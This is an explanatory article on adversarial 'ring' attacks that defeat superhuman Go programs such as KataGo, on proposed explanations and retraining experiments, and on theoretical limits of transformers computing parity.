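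An error of this size can reverse the outcome of a capturing race, in which two groups try to fill each other's liberties first. Suppose White has filled all but 5 of the ring's liberties, and the white group it is racing against has 12, none of them shared. Black is too far behind to win. But after 40 rounds, the counts have gone around the ring twice in each direction, and the 5 liberties have become 20, or 21 at a stone with a liberty of its own. By that count Black is well ahead and can safely play elsewhere, as KataGo does in the games it loses.

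No one has shown that KataGo performs this calculation. A real network passes on many numbers at once, transforms them differently in every layer, and could learn to stop a count from growing past a useful size. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that some of KataGo's layers also combine information from the whole board in a single step. That step avoids the limit on distance, but a total for the whole board does not show which liberties belong to which group.

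To count correctly on a ring, a network would have to include in each message where its liberties came from or which parts of the loop it had already covered. Wu compares the miscounting to a common programming error, in which a program that explores a graph without a list of visited points works on trees but circles endlessly on loops. Adding the list fixes the program but takes more memory. For a Go board, a complete list needs one bit for each of 361 points, while a plain count needs at most nine bits. The network would have to learn this more complicated method from data where the simple one is almost always right.

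### The evidence for the explanation

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. He compared three cases in which a group surrounds enemy stones. In case A the surrounding group connects to itself, and in cases B and C it does not. KataGo consistently misjudged positions like A but not positions like B or C.

An experimenter can use a crosscut to open a loop without letting the enclosed stones escape. A crosscut is a 2 by 2 square with black stones on one diagonal and white stones on the other. Neither pair is connected, so the black loop is broken, but the white stones inside still have no link to the white stones outside. Wu reported that in many positions this edit removed the error even though the other features that matter for the fight stayed the same.

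Wang and colleagues found the same thing with even smaller changes. In one position from a real game, they broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. This altered the score by at most one point and did not change the best next moves, any group's liberties, or which groups would live. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

These comparisons rule out a rival explanation that several people suggested after the first games, which is that KataGo treats the space inside the ring as an eye or assumes that the stones inside are dead. A reply in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, points out that B and C also surround enemy stones with liberties of their own. If the enclosed stones caused the error, it would affect those positions too.

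According to the same reply, the error should not depend on who owns the ring. If the network overrates rings, KataGo will neglect to defend its own and to kill its opponent's. Another participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* had already noticed the second mistake in one of the adversary's games, where KataGo started a complicated fight or played elsewhere when it could simply have killed a large circular group.

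The error can persist when the ring is broken. Wang and colleagues found rings with one stone missing in games that the adversary lost, and they show a position where KataGo's network misjudges such a group. The network probably still treats these rings as closed. Black could still fill the gap, whereas in Wu's crosscuts white stones block the connection permanently. A network that counts liberties along likely connections as well as actual ones would behave this way, although neither Wu nor Wang and colleagues tested that idea.

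KataGo has no trouble with small loops, such as the ring of eight stones around a one-point eye. A few layers are enough to cover the whole shape, it occurs in almost every game, and a network has to learn it to recognise eyes. Even a solid 2 by 2 block is a loop of four stones, and counts would circulate in it under the simple rule, so the network must have learned a better method for compact shapes. Wu's explanation is consistent with this only if that method fails to extend to large loops, and he gives a reason why it would fail.

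Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. He based this on professional Go, where a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Even when a network miscounts such a ring's liberties, the group often survives anyway, so the mistake is not penalized in training. Wu also pointed out that KataGo's evaluations of rings changed dramatically within two months once its training included a small share of games starting from such positions. He argued that this small addition would not have had so much effect if rings had been common before.

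He was more than 70 percent confident, and not only in the circulating counts. Even if the details are wrong, he wrote, the combination of a convolutional network and scarce data is probably the main reason for the error. His position edits support the first part of his explanation, that a closed loop triggers the error. They do not establish what the network computes on a closed loop, because any method that fails on closed loops would produce the same results.

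### Two false eyes that keep a group alive

Rings also break the usual rule for telling real eyes from false ones. An eye is false if the stones around it are not all connected to one another, because the opponent may then be able to capture some of them and destroy the eye. Players judge this from the four points diagonal to the eye. In the middle of the board, an eye is usually false if the opponent controls two or more of these points, and real otherwise.

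The two-headed dragon is an exception. Suppose two black chains, A and B, together surround an empty point p, and White holds two of the diagonal points between them. By the usual rule, p is a false eye. If the chains meet only at p, White can fill A's other liberties, then play at p and capture A.

Suppose the chains also meet in the same way at a second empty point q on the other side of the board. When White has filled every other liberty, A and B both still have p and q. A white stone at p would have no liberties and would capture nothing, since both chains still have q. The same holds at q, so White can never capture either chain, even though both eyes look false.

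Whether p works as an eye depends on whether the chains meet again at q, which no window around p can show. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that even human players find the shape confusing at first, but usually understand it quickly once it is explained. He had learned from earlier tests that AlphaZero-style programs often misjudge it.

The dragon complicates the idea that networks simply overcount. A network that relies on the diagonal rule would classify a living dragon as dead, the opposite of the error from circulating counts, which make a dying ring look alive. The two errors could also cancel. Wu, writing as lightvector, noted that some rings are alive because false eyes work in them, so an overcount can give the right answer by luck.

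Wu nevertheless recommends that researchers looking for the mechanism check for miscounted eyes before miscounted liberties. Even a correct liberty count can mean different things in different fights, because expert play depends on how many moves the opponent actually needs to capture the group. For example, if a group has two liberties, one of them in an eye, and the opponent must make a connecting move before safely playing on the other, capturing the group takes three moves. A large count also does not guarantee survival if every surrounding enemy group is permanently alive.

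Eyes are a simpler case than liberties because a network has to count only to two, and a group with two or more eyes is alive whatever surrounds it. If a network counts a ring's only eye twice, its value output should reflect near certainty that the group lives, though the group may well be dead. This prediction is more specific than any about liberties, and opening the loop should reverse the evaluation.

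### What remains in doubt

The LessWrong post Wu was commenting on questioned whether miscounted liberties could fully explain the failure, because KataGo correctly solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo fails on such problems only when a large loop is present. His reply is a good answer to the claim that interior liberties cause the failure, but the doubt about the mechanism remains.

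Networks also make errors on large groups that Wu's explanation does not cover. Users of Leela Zero had recorded positions where the program could not tell that a large group was one move from capture, or would be after certain moves. Wu took these as a sign that the networks learn many rules of thumb that nearly always work instead of a general method for counting liberties.

The adversary's training history supports the same conclusion. About 40 percent of the way through, before it settled on rings, the adversary was already beating KataGo without search by attacking large groups with few liberties, amid many single stones that KataGo could have captured. Most of these groups were not rings. KataGo often lost by filling one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups. This attack almost never worked once KataGo used 4,096 visits, but the attack on rings still worked. The network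 thus seems to have trouble with large groups in general, and rings may be the case where its error is big enough and lasts long enough to defeat search.

Another difficulty is that KataGo receives some liberty counts as input, already computed by ordinary code, whereas Leela Zero receives only the positions of the stones, the recent moves and whose turn it is. Both programs misjudge rings. If circulating counts are responsible, they probably involve something broader than the number of liberties, such as the group's strength or its number of eyes.

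An analysis of the network's internal activity could settle the question. Wang and colleagues began one by comparing how the attacked network responds to pairs of positions that differ only in whether a ring is closed. The network has 40 main blocks of layers, and each block produces 256 channels, maps with one number for each point of the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the closed and the broken ring, while earlier layers showed nothing comparable.

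The same channels stood out in a comparison of the attacked network with a later version that had trained on rings. They also differed, though less strongly, when the ring was alive. The unusual differences disappeared in a control where the loop was already open in both positions. So the channels respond to whether a loop is closed, and training on rings changes them.

A circulating total would produce this difference, but so would a detector for closed loops or a later step that misuses correct information. Wang and colleagues suggest looking further at these channels, but warn that the channels may not be the root of the problem, since the networks already diverge noticeably from about layer 21. In the discussion with Wu, Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's internals, mentioned a group that had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had not got very far. She thought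 it probably would not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works.

In the later Go Magic interview, Wu is more cautious about the cause than he was in 2023. He says people are not entirely sure why neural networks make this mistake, and mentions both that rings are rare in training and that rules that work for ordinary groups fail on them. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples of rings, but he regards the underlying problem as unsolved. Capturing races can involve shared liberties, eyes of different sizes, repeated captures and three or four groups at once, and a ring can occur in any of these combinations. He says the network still fails when the ring is large enough and the position has the right mix of these factors.

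## Experiments on whether the convolutional network is the cause

All the programs known to misjudge rings use both convolution and self-play, so comparing them cannot show which one causes the error. Researchers have since changed the network's design and the games it learns from to see which change removes the error.

### Four suspected causes

David Wu blamed scarce data and convolution, which encourages counts that circulate around a ring. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests that self-play may be the cause. A program that plays only a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side attacks a ring and neither learns that the ring was weak. The cause may also be deep learning in general, if any network that learns by gradient descent settles on whatever rule works in nearly all of its training examples.

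| Suspected cause | A transformer that learns by self-play | Adding rings to the training games |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | judges rings correctly | helps, but new kinds of ring still cause errors |
| Scarce data | misjudges rings | removes the error |
| Self-play | misjudges rings | removes the error only for positions that self-play would not have reached unaided |
| Deep learning in general | misjudges rings | helps, but new kinds of ring still cause errors |

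If self-play is the cause, a network that learns from human games should also judge rings better. The causes overlap, since self-play may worsen a network's judgment of rings only because it produces so few of them.

### A transformer that taught itself Go

Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer and kept the same inputs and output layers. The transformer divides the board into squares of 2 by 2 points, so a full board, padded to 20 by 20, becomes 100 tokens.

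The transformer learned only from its own games. Other researchers had trained Go transformers on games played by convolutional programs, and such a transformer could inherit those programs' blind spots. Tseng and colleagues began with a 4-layer network, then used 8 layers and then 16, and each larger network first trained on the games of the smaller ones. The whole process took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor, less than 3 percent of the computation used to train the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked.

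Transformers learned Go more slowly than convolutional networks. As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a 10-block convolutional network in the same way. It ended up slightly stronger than the 8-layer transformer, which had five times as many weights. But with 65,536 visits per move, the 16-layer transformer had an estimated rating of 3,974, above the highest rating any person had reached, 3,877. A faster version with slightly weaker search beat the professional Yilun Yang and won one of two games against another professional, Ryan Li.

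The "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult opening sequence in the corner, decided the game that the transformer lost to Li. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developers fixed by adding positions from the sequence to the training games. The transformer was not trained on those positions. Missing data therefore caused the same weakness in two different designs, and adding data fixed it in KataGo, where the developers tried this.

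The attacker that Wang and colleagues had trained against KataGo beat the transformer in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits without any further training, which is close to its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. After a further 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, it won 78 percent of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. This shows that rings defeat the transformer even when it plays better than any person. It doesn't show that beating the transformer takes little compute, because the attacker's training, including its original training, took almost five times as much compute as the transformer's.

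In one game described on the project's page *Vision transformer*, the transformer completed a ring around the attacker's central group by move 248 and captured that group at move 255. The attacker then built a new group in the empty space. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the attacker captured it at move 335. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo by hand, also beat the transformer with a ring attack. This was the easiest of the attacks he copied by hand in the study.

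A constructed position on an 11 by 11 board isolates the error. Black is winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 percent over ten trials. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to open the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7 percent. Increasing the search to 2,048 visits corrected the mistake, lowering the estimate for the original position to 6.5 percent.

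### What the transformer result rules out

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional architectures are not the cause, but they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer or some other design might solve the problem. The project's *Vision transformer* page leaves out this caveat and says the result rules out convolution as the root cause.

The experiment refutes the claim that only convolutional networks misjudge rings. It also makes it unlikely that each design fails for a separate reason, because the attacker trained against the transformer also beat the convolutional control network, which it had never played. In both networks the weakness appeared early in training and grew as they became stronger, so the transformer's short training is a poor explanation for its errors.

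Wu's account of the counting could still be correct, because a transformer can also count from neighbour to neighbour. It can learn to give nearly all its attention to adjacent tokens, and each layer then moves a count one token further along the group, as a convolutional layer moves it one point. An 11 by 11 board covers 36 tokens, and a plain loop around it crosses at most 20 of them. Counts travelling in both directions around the loop would meet within 10 layers. In a 16-layer network, they could then pass each other and count some liberties twice.

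The same arithmetic weakens the objection that 16 layers are too few. Tseng and colleagues point out that a network that was only too shallow should do better on small boards, where distances are shorter. The transformer nevertheless remained highly vulnerable on 13 by 13 boards. A transformer could also use its longer reach to join stretches of a group, doubling their length in each round, so a loop of 20 tokens would need only about five rounds. Weights that do this therefore probably exist, though nobody has constructed them for a Go network.

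If the transformer does count from neighbour to neighbour, the explanation for rings needs only a small correction. Convolution would be one way to arrive at a count that fails on loops, and training on games with few rings would lead other designs to the same count. Tseng and colleagues did not report an analysis of the transformer's internal activity, so its method is unknown. The experiment also can't distinguish between scarce data, self-play and deep learning in general as causes, because the transformer would be expected to fail under any of them.

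### Mixing convolution with attention

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. Each point of the board has its own token, so the network keeps information about single stones when it switches from one kind of block to the other.

One experiment compared arrangements of six blocks on a 9 by 9 board, with each network trained on a million games of self-play. The best network repeated two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block, and won 60.8 percent of its games against a set of KataGo networks. A purely convolutional network won 54.6 percent and a pure transformer 39.9 percent. Starting with a transformer block also gave poor results, which suggests that a network benefits from processing local shapes before it combines distant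 ones.

Self-play on the full board would have taken too much computation, so Ju and colleagues trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human players. One network was purely convolutional, and the other had transformer blocks in place of three of the ten. They then tested both networks on 24 of the games in which the original attacker had led KataGo into a ring.

In the first test, each network predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and Ju and colleagues averaged the squared errors. A stone contributes 4 if the network is certain of the wrong owner and 1 if it is undecided. The convolutional network averaged 2.58, which is worse than if it had been undecided about every stone. The mixed network averaged 1.07, so it was wrong much less often or less confidently, but its score was still no better than being undecided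 throughout.

In the second test, each network played the attacker 30 times from each of the 24 openings. The attacker won 70.44 percent of these games against the convolutional network and 23.91 percent against the mixed network.

The convolutional network's failure is evidence against self-play as the cause, because this network learned only from human games yet misjudged the rings as confidently as a program trained by self-play. The lost games alone would be weaker evidence, because the transformer and the convolutional network are both far weaker than KataGo and started from positions in which the ring already existed. The errors in predicted ownership do not depend on how well a network plays afterwards. Human games may not do much to make up for the missing data, however, because important rings are rare in them too. KataGo, the transformer and the convolutional network all learned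 from games in which rings almost never decided anything.

Both networks learned from the same games for the same number of steps, so the difference between them shows that design matters as well. This is consistent with the result of Tseng and colleagues, who also found hints that a transformer is slightly more robust than a convolutional network of equal strength. But Ju and colleagues tested their network only against an attacker that had trained against KataGo. The same attacker won 2.5 percent of games against the pure transformer before training against it and 78 percent afterwards, although the transformer searched much more in the later games. Nobody has reported training an attacker against ResTNet, so the 23.91 percent figure is weak evidence of how it would fare against an attacker trained to exploit it.

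### Ladders

In Go, a ladder is a capturing sequence that runs diagonally across the board. It starts when Black reduces a white stone to one liberty. White extends from the stone and now has two liberties. Black fills one of them, so White has to extend again, at a right angle to the last move. The moves repeat in a staircase until White reaches the edge of the board, runs out of liberties and loses the whole chain. If another white stone stands in the path, White connects to it, gains a liberty and escapes. A stone in the opposite corner can therefore decide whether a ladder that starts 15 lines away works.

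Beginners at Go learn ladders quickly. People read them by following the sequence in their heads, often for 30 moves or more. According to Facebook AI (2019), which developed ELF OpenGo, neither that program nor AlphaZero fully mastered ladders.

Ladders, like rings, depend on distant parts of the board, but a ladder does not close on itself. Information that travels along it never returns to its starting point, so nothing is counted twice. Ladders therefore test how well a network carries information over a distance, without the extra difficulty of a loop.

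Ju and colleagues collected about 1.65 million ladders from human games, half of which ended in escape. They froze the weights of their two networks and trained only a small added output on each to predict the result. This output is unlikely to predict well unless the frozen network already computes something about ladders. On 166,500 new ladders, it was right 59.15 percent of the time with the convolutional network and 80.01 percent with the mixed one. Guessing "escape" every time would give 50 percent. But Ju and colleagues counted hesitant predictions as wrong, so the convolutional network may compute more about ladders than its score suggests.

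Since the transformer blocks also helped with ladders, some of their benefit on rings probably comes from longer reach. A network that sees a whole ring at once may learn to recognise typical rings in danger without learning a way of counting that works on every ring. The experiments do not show which of these it learned.

A convolutional network can learn at least part of the skill of reading ladders. Haoxing Du traced Leela Zero's judgement of ladders to a very small share of the network's components. KataGo provides no evidence on this question because ordinary code finds the ladders and marks them in the network's input, as David Wu (lightvector) explained in *A new run of KataGo released*. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained received the same marks.

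### Adding rings to KataGo's training

Soon after the attack became known, KataGo's developers began to treat the problem as one of missing training data. In December 2022, they began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. Go players contributed other rings they had come across, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. These games begin with a ring already on the board, so KataGo trains on what happens to it.

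This worked against the original attacker, which then rarely won. But Wang and colleagues kept training the attacker against an improved KataGo network from May 2023, and it began to win again. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, compared with KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
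| May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | gift (not a ring) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The percentages in the last column include the training that attackers inherited from earlier attackers. The extra training for the larger ring took 293 GPU-days, less than 1 percent of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the network that the attacker defeated.

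In February 2024, between the last two networks, Wu added positions from both December attacks to the training. The ring attack that had won 65 percent of its games then won 3 percent against the network of May 2024, and the gift attack won none of 200. KataGo learned to resist this ring attack sooner than it had the original one. The successful new attacker built a longer and larger ring than before. It could also beat older networks, so the added training had not created the weakness it exploited.

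The added positions made KataGo harder to beat. The ring attacker of December 2023 always built nearly the same shape inside the ring, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left the attacker fewer shapes that worked. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat KataGo at 512 visits when he copied that attack by hand. With the larger ring, he beat the same network on his third attempt, even at 4,096 visits.

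After a year and a half of training that included rings, KataGo had learned the ones it had seen but still misjudged a slightly different one. This suggests that a small number of missing examples was not the whole cause. Either the network cannot represent or find a general rule, or the added rings were still too few and too similar to make it need one.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried much more adversarial training. They started with the network that had lost to the original attack and had it play 18 percent of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. Once it had learned to beat the attacker, they froze it and trained the attacker until it could win again. They repeated this for nine rounds.

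In each round the defender, using 256 visits, soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the latest attacker but rarely reached 100 percent. It also held up against all earlier attackers, and its general play suffered only slightly. But the ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 59 percent of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. This attacker's entire training used 26 percent as much compute as the defender's.

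To check that this result was not specific to the sequence, the researchers trained two other attackers directly against the final defender. One started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to build rings, and it still learned to build one. The two attackers won 81 and 91 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096, so the nine rounds gave some protection against new attackers.

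All nine attackers used rings and differed mostly in the group inside. That group was very large in the second round and small in the fourth to sixth. The seventh and eighth attackers built it around kos, places where the two players can take turns capturing a single stone, and the ninth settled on a small diamond. A person can defend against all of these attacks the same way, by capturing the inner group before the ring is captured.

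This record fits Wu's remark about the many combinations in which a ring can occur. If shared liberties, eyes, repeated captures and neighbouring groups each had only five variants, there would be 625 combinations, before counting the size of the ring or its place on the board. A program that learns them case by case will keep meeting new ones for a long time, while a rule that identifies the group and counts each of its liberties once would cover them all.

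The computation required limited the number of rounds. The nine attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as the 282 for the nine defences. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, and they propose looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computation. They also propose methods that would make a network generalise from fewer examples, which existing training does not do.

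Every network in these retraining experiments was convolutional. Tseng and colleagues did not add rings to the transformer's training, nor did Ju and colleagues add them to ResTNet's. Convolution may therefore still make it hard to generalise from one ring to another, even though replacing it is not enough to prevent the error in the first place.

### An error that needs no ring

The gift attack exploits a mistake KataGo makes in a small area of the board. Go's superko rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker sets up a position where KataGo can give up two stones and would normally capture one back. KataGo gives them up, although it gains nothing by doing so, and the attacker captures them. Superko makes the recapture illegal because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life.

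A person would not offer the stones. KataGo had trained under this rule and receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The attacker still won 91 percent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits. Wu later found that older KataGo networks also misevaluate such positions.

Strong Go networks can therefore have serious blind spots that involve neither a loop nor a long distance. Unlike the ring attack, the gift attack becomes much less successful when KataGo searches more than about 1,024 visits, because the punishment for the gift always comes within a few moves and search can find it. The capture of a ring can become inevitable long before it happens. Tseng and colleagues note that this is why an attacker who uses a ring only has to hide the danger in one place, whereas the gift attack has to make KataGo look at the right area briefly and then stop.

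### KataGo's transformer networks of 2026

In the study by Tseng and colleagues, transformers played Go worse than convolutional networks for the same amount of computation. But by August 2026, KataGo had added support for transformers, and its release notes describe them as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a post by the commercial game-analysis service AI Sensei, says the strongest of the new networks gives better analysis at essentially the same speed and misreads complicated fights less often. The post includes no measurements to support this claim and does not mention rings.

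There appears to be no published test of the new networks on circular groups, either from KataGo's developers or from players. Greater strength is not a reason to expect an improvement, since both networks that Tseng and colleagues trained became easier to beat with rings as they grew stronger. Testing the new networks on Wu's pairs of positions with closed and opened loops would give a first answer without training an attacker. But if they learned from KataGo's main training games, which have included rings since 2022, a good result could be due to either attention or those rings. To tell which, a researcher would have to train a convolutional network on the same games and then train a new attacker against each network.

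## Counting, parity and long paths in transformers

A Go-playing transformer trained by self-play misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones, even though it could attend to the whole board from its first layer. Attending to every symbol does not make a global property easy to compute, because an attention head returns a weighted average of the tokens it attends to. In an average over n symbols, each symbol usually has a weight of about 1/n.

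If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 bits, it returns 0.500 when 500 of them are ones and 0.501 when 501 are. To tell odd from even, the rest of the network has to turn 1,001 possible values, spaced a thousandth apart, into alternating answers. A layer of ReLU units can do this by computing a zigzag function, but it needs about one unit per bit. A transformer uses the same weights for short and long inputs, so a layer of a given width can't do this for inputs much longer than that width.

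### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function on a given string is the number of single symbols whose change would change the output. For parity on n bits it is always n, since flipping any bit changes whether the number of ones is odd or even. It can be lower for majority, which tests whether more than half the bits are ones. For example, a five-bit string with three ones has sensitivity 3, because flipping any of the ones loses the majority and flipping a zero keeps it.

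| Ones among five bits | Number of strings | Sensitivity of parity | Sensitivity of majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Averaged over all 32 five-bit strings, the sensitivity of majority is about 1.9 and that of parity is 5. At 101 bits the averages are about 8 and 101, because the average for majority grows only like √n. A function that copies the first bit has sensitivity 1 at every length.

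A single attention head can compute majority by averaging the bits and subtracting slightly more than one half. Differences of 1/n in the average matter for majority only when ones and zeros are almost balanced, but they matter for parity on every string.

### Correct answers with vanishing confidence

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, formalized this dilution in two theorems. Both concern a transformer whose layers, heads and weights do not change with the length of the string.

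Hahn proved a theorem about hard attention, in which each head copies from the single position with the highest score. For any such network and any long enough string, a small share of the symbols can be fixed so that the heads attend to them and the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols. Parity still depends on every symbol left unfixed, so the network must get some strings wrong. A hard-attention network can recognise strings made only of ones, because one head can look for a zero. Fixing a single symbol to zero determines the answer to that problem, whereas parity is undetermined until every symbol is fixed. Hahn's proof removes one layer at a time and takes the idea of fixing inputs from the circuit proofs of Furst, Saxe and Sipser.

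Actual transformers use soft attention, which spreads its weight over many positions. Hahn proved that changing one symbol then moves the network's final state by at most a constant divided by the string's length. The constant depends on the weights, and the proof assumes that the network's other operations cannot magnify small differences without limit. As strings get longer, the network's output probabilities for odd and even strings therefore approach each other, and its cross-entropy, the usual training loss, approaches that of random guessing.

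This theorem does not limit accuracy. A network that gives odd strings a 50.001 percent chance of being odd, and even strings 49.999 percent, always picks the right answer, but with nearly the lowest possible confidence. Hahn explains that he could not rule out perfect accuracy because a proof that soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas would also settle a long-open problem about circuits.

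### Turning a count into a position

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, found weights with which a transformer with two layers of two heads each correctly computes parity for strings of any length. The transformer places a special token at position 0 and labels each position i with i/n, where n is the length including the special token, and with +1 if i is even or −1 if i is odd.

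In the first layer, one head averages all the tokens equally, so every position receives k/n, where k is the number of ones. The network then compares k/n with each position's label i/n. Three ReLU units produce a signal of 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even ones, and the output is the difference between the two heads' results. The string 0110100 has three ones, so the signal appears at position 3, an odd position, whatever bit is there.

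Chiang and Cholak ran the construction on random strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it got every answer right. Its confidence falls as strings get longer, as Hahn's theorem requires. For even n, the final score has magnitude 2·tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant the designer can choose. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 50.00004 percent.

Layer normalisation can restore the confidence. This standard operation rescales each token's list of numbers to a fixed spread, so it can enlarge a tiny score to full size, and it breaks the smoothness that Hahn assumed. Chiang and Cholak proved that it can make the loss as small as desired at any length. But software adds a small constant to the formula to avoid dividing by zero, and with that constant their network again became less confident as the strings grew.

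### How few layers and heads are enough

The label i/n is awkward for models that generate text, since the length of the text isn't known when the first tokens are processed. Two 2025 constructions, one by Alexander Kozachinskiy and Tomasz Steifer and one by Andy Yang and colleagues, avoid the label but have other requirements. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) compare them and add a fourth in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*.

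| Construction | Layers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | Position labels that depend on the length of the string |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | Every token sees every other token; labels may grow at any rate |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | Hard attention, and layer normalisation without the added constant |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | Labels that grow no faster than a power of the position |

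The four-layer construction uses soft attention, needs no layer normalisation and works whether or not tokens can attend to later ones. Its labels include the tenth power of the position, which is 10³⁰ at position 1,000, so it gives little reason to expect training to find anything similar.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that one layer cannot compute parity on long strings. In one layer, each head outputs one sum divided by another, and each term in these sums depends on a single bit. The steps after attention are the same for every length, so the answer depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, whose degree does not grow with n. Daniel Kane showed in 2014 that the sign of such a polynomial has an average sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n. The average sensitivity of parity is n, so no choice of weights works for long strings. Kane's bound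 is nearly exact, because majority is the sign of such a polynomial and has an average sensitivity of order √n.

The theorem allows unlimited precision and any position labels, even ones that depend on the string's length, but it assumes that the number of heads and the width stay fixed. If the width can grow with the length, one layer can compute parity by averaging the bits and applying a zigzag function to the average.

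Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) found in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that a single attention layer needs exactly k heads to compute the parity of k bits, regardless of the network's width or numerical precision. This result applies when the layer is followed only by a comparison of two output scores.

The case of one head and two bits shows why. The network answers "even" when its score S/D is at least zero and "odd" when it is negative. D is always positive, so only the sign of S matters. S is a constant plus one term for each bit, so S(0,0) + S(1,1) = S(0,1) + S(1,0). Correct answers would make the left side at least zero and the right side negative, which is a contradiction. For the same reason, a perceptron that weighs two points separately cannot compute their parity.

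With k heads and k + 1 bits, multiplying the score by all the denominators gives a sum of products with k factors each. Each factor depends on at most one bit, so each product is unaffected by at least one of the k + 1 bits. If we add this sum over all strings, with a plus sign for even strings and a minus sign for odd ones, the total is zero, because each product's values on two strings that differ only in that bit cancel. The total would be positive if every answer were correct, so at least one answer is wrong.

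In the matching construction, each 1 adds one unit to a head's total attention before the softmax divides by that total, and the question token at the end adds a different amount in each head. For two bits with c ones, the first head can contribute 1 + 3.75/(c + 1) and the second −8.75/(c + 2).

| Ones in the string | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.750 | −4.375 | 0.375 | even |
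| 1 | 2.875 | −2.917 | −0.042 | odd |
| 2 | 2.250 | −2.188 | 0.063 | even |

A more powerful final step reduces the number of heads needed. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) lets the network apply a rational function, one polynomial divided by another, to the output of its h heads. If the function has degree at most p, then h times p must be at least n/4. For the 400 points of Rosenblatt's perceptron, a network with ten heads would need a final step of degree 10 or more.

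### Why training rarely finds the weights

Large language models have dozens of layers, well above the minimum of two. But Chiang and Cholak failed to train a transformer to compute parity, both with the same layers, heads and position labels as their working construction and with many other settings.

To see why, they started from their working weights and varied the one that computes k/n, whose correct value is 1. The loss rose and fell so quickly around that value that gradient descent would have trouble returning to it after even a small displacement. This happens because a weight of 1.01 makes the network attend to the position nearest 1.01k. With 40 ones, that is still position 40, and the answer is right. With 100 ones it is 101, and the answer is wrong. With 200 ones it is 202, which is also even, so the answer is right again. An error of one percent in the weight therefore barely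 raises the loss on a training set of short strings, but it can make the answer wrong on longer ones.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that every transformer that computes parity is fragile in this way if it has more than 12 times as many numbers per token as layers. On long enough strings, even a tiny change to all its weights in a random direction drastically alters the output. With answers written as +1 and −1, the average squared change in the output approaches 1 for wide networks, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0. The theorem predicts no such fragility for majority, because majority's average sensitivity is small compared with n.

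A transformer can reach high sensitivity through large weights or through layer normalisation that greatly magnifies small differences. Layer normalisation does this only when the numbers it rescales are almost equal. A random change to the weights usually destroys this near-equality and the sensitivity that depends on it.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of a single length between 4 and 30, ten times for each length and function. For parity, the loss rose more steeply around the final weights as the strings got longer. For majority and two simpler functions, the steepness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly depended on length. Among 39 successful runs on parity of 25 bits, the loss dropped suddenly just as the steepness rose sharply. The experiments also show that transformers can learn parity at a short, fixed length, but not how reliably, since Hahn and Rofin discarded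 the runs that failed.

Transformers also tend to learn less sensitive functions when the training data fit more than one function. Hahn and Rofin generated random functions of 10-bit strings, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and had them label the rest. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and the difference was larger with smaller training sets.

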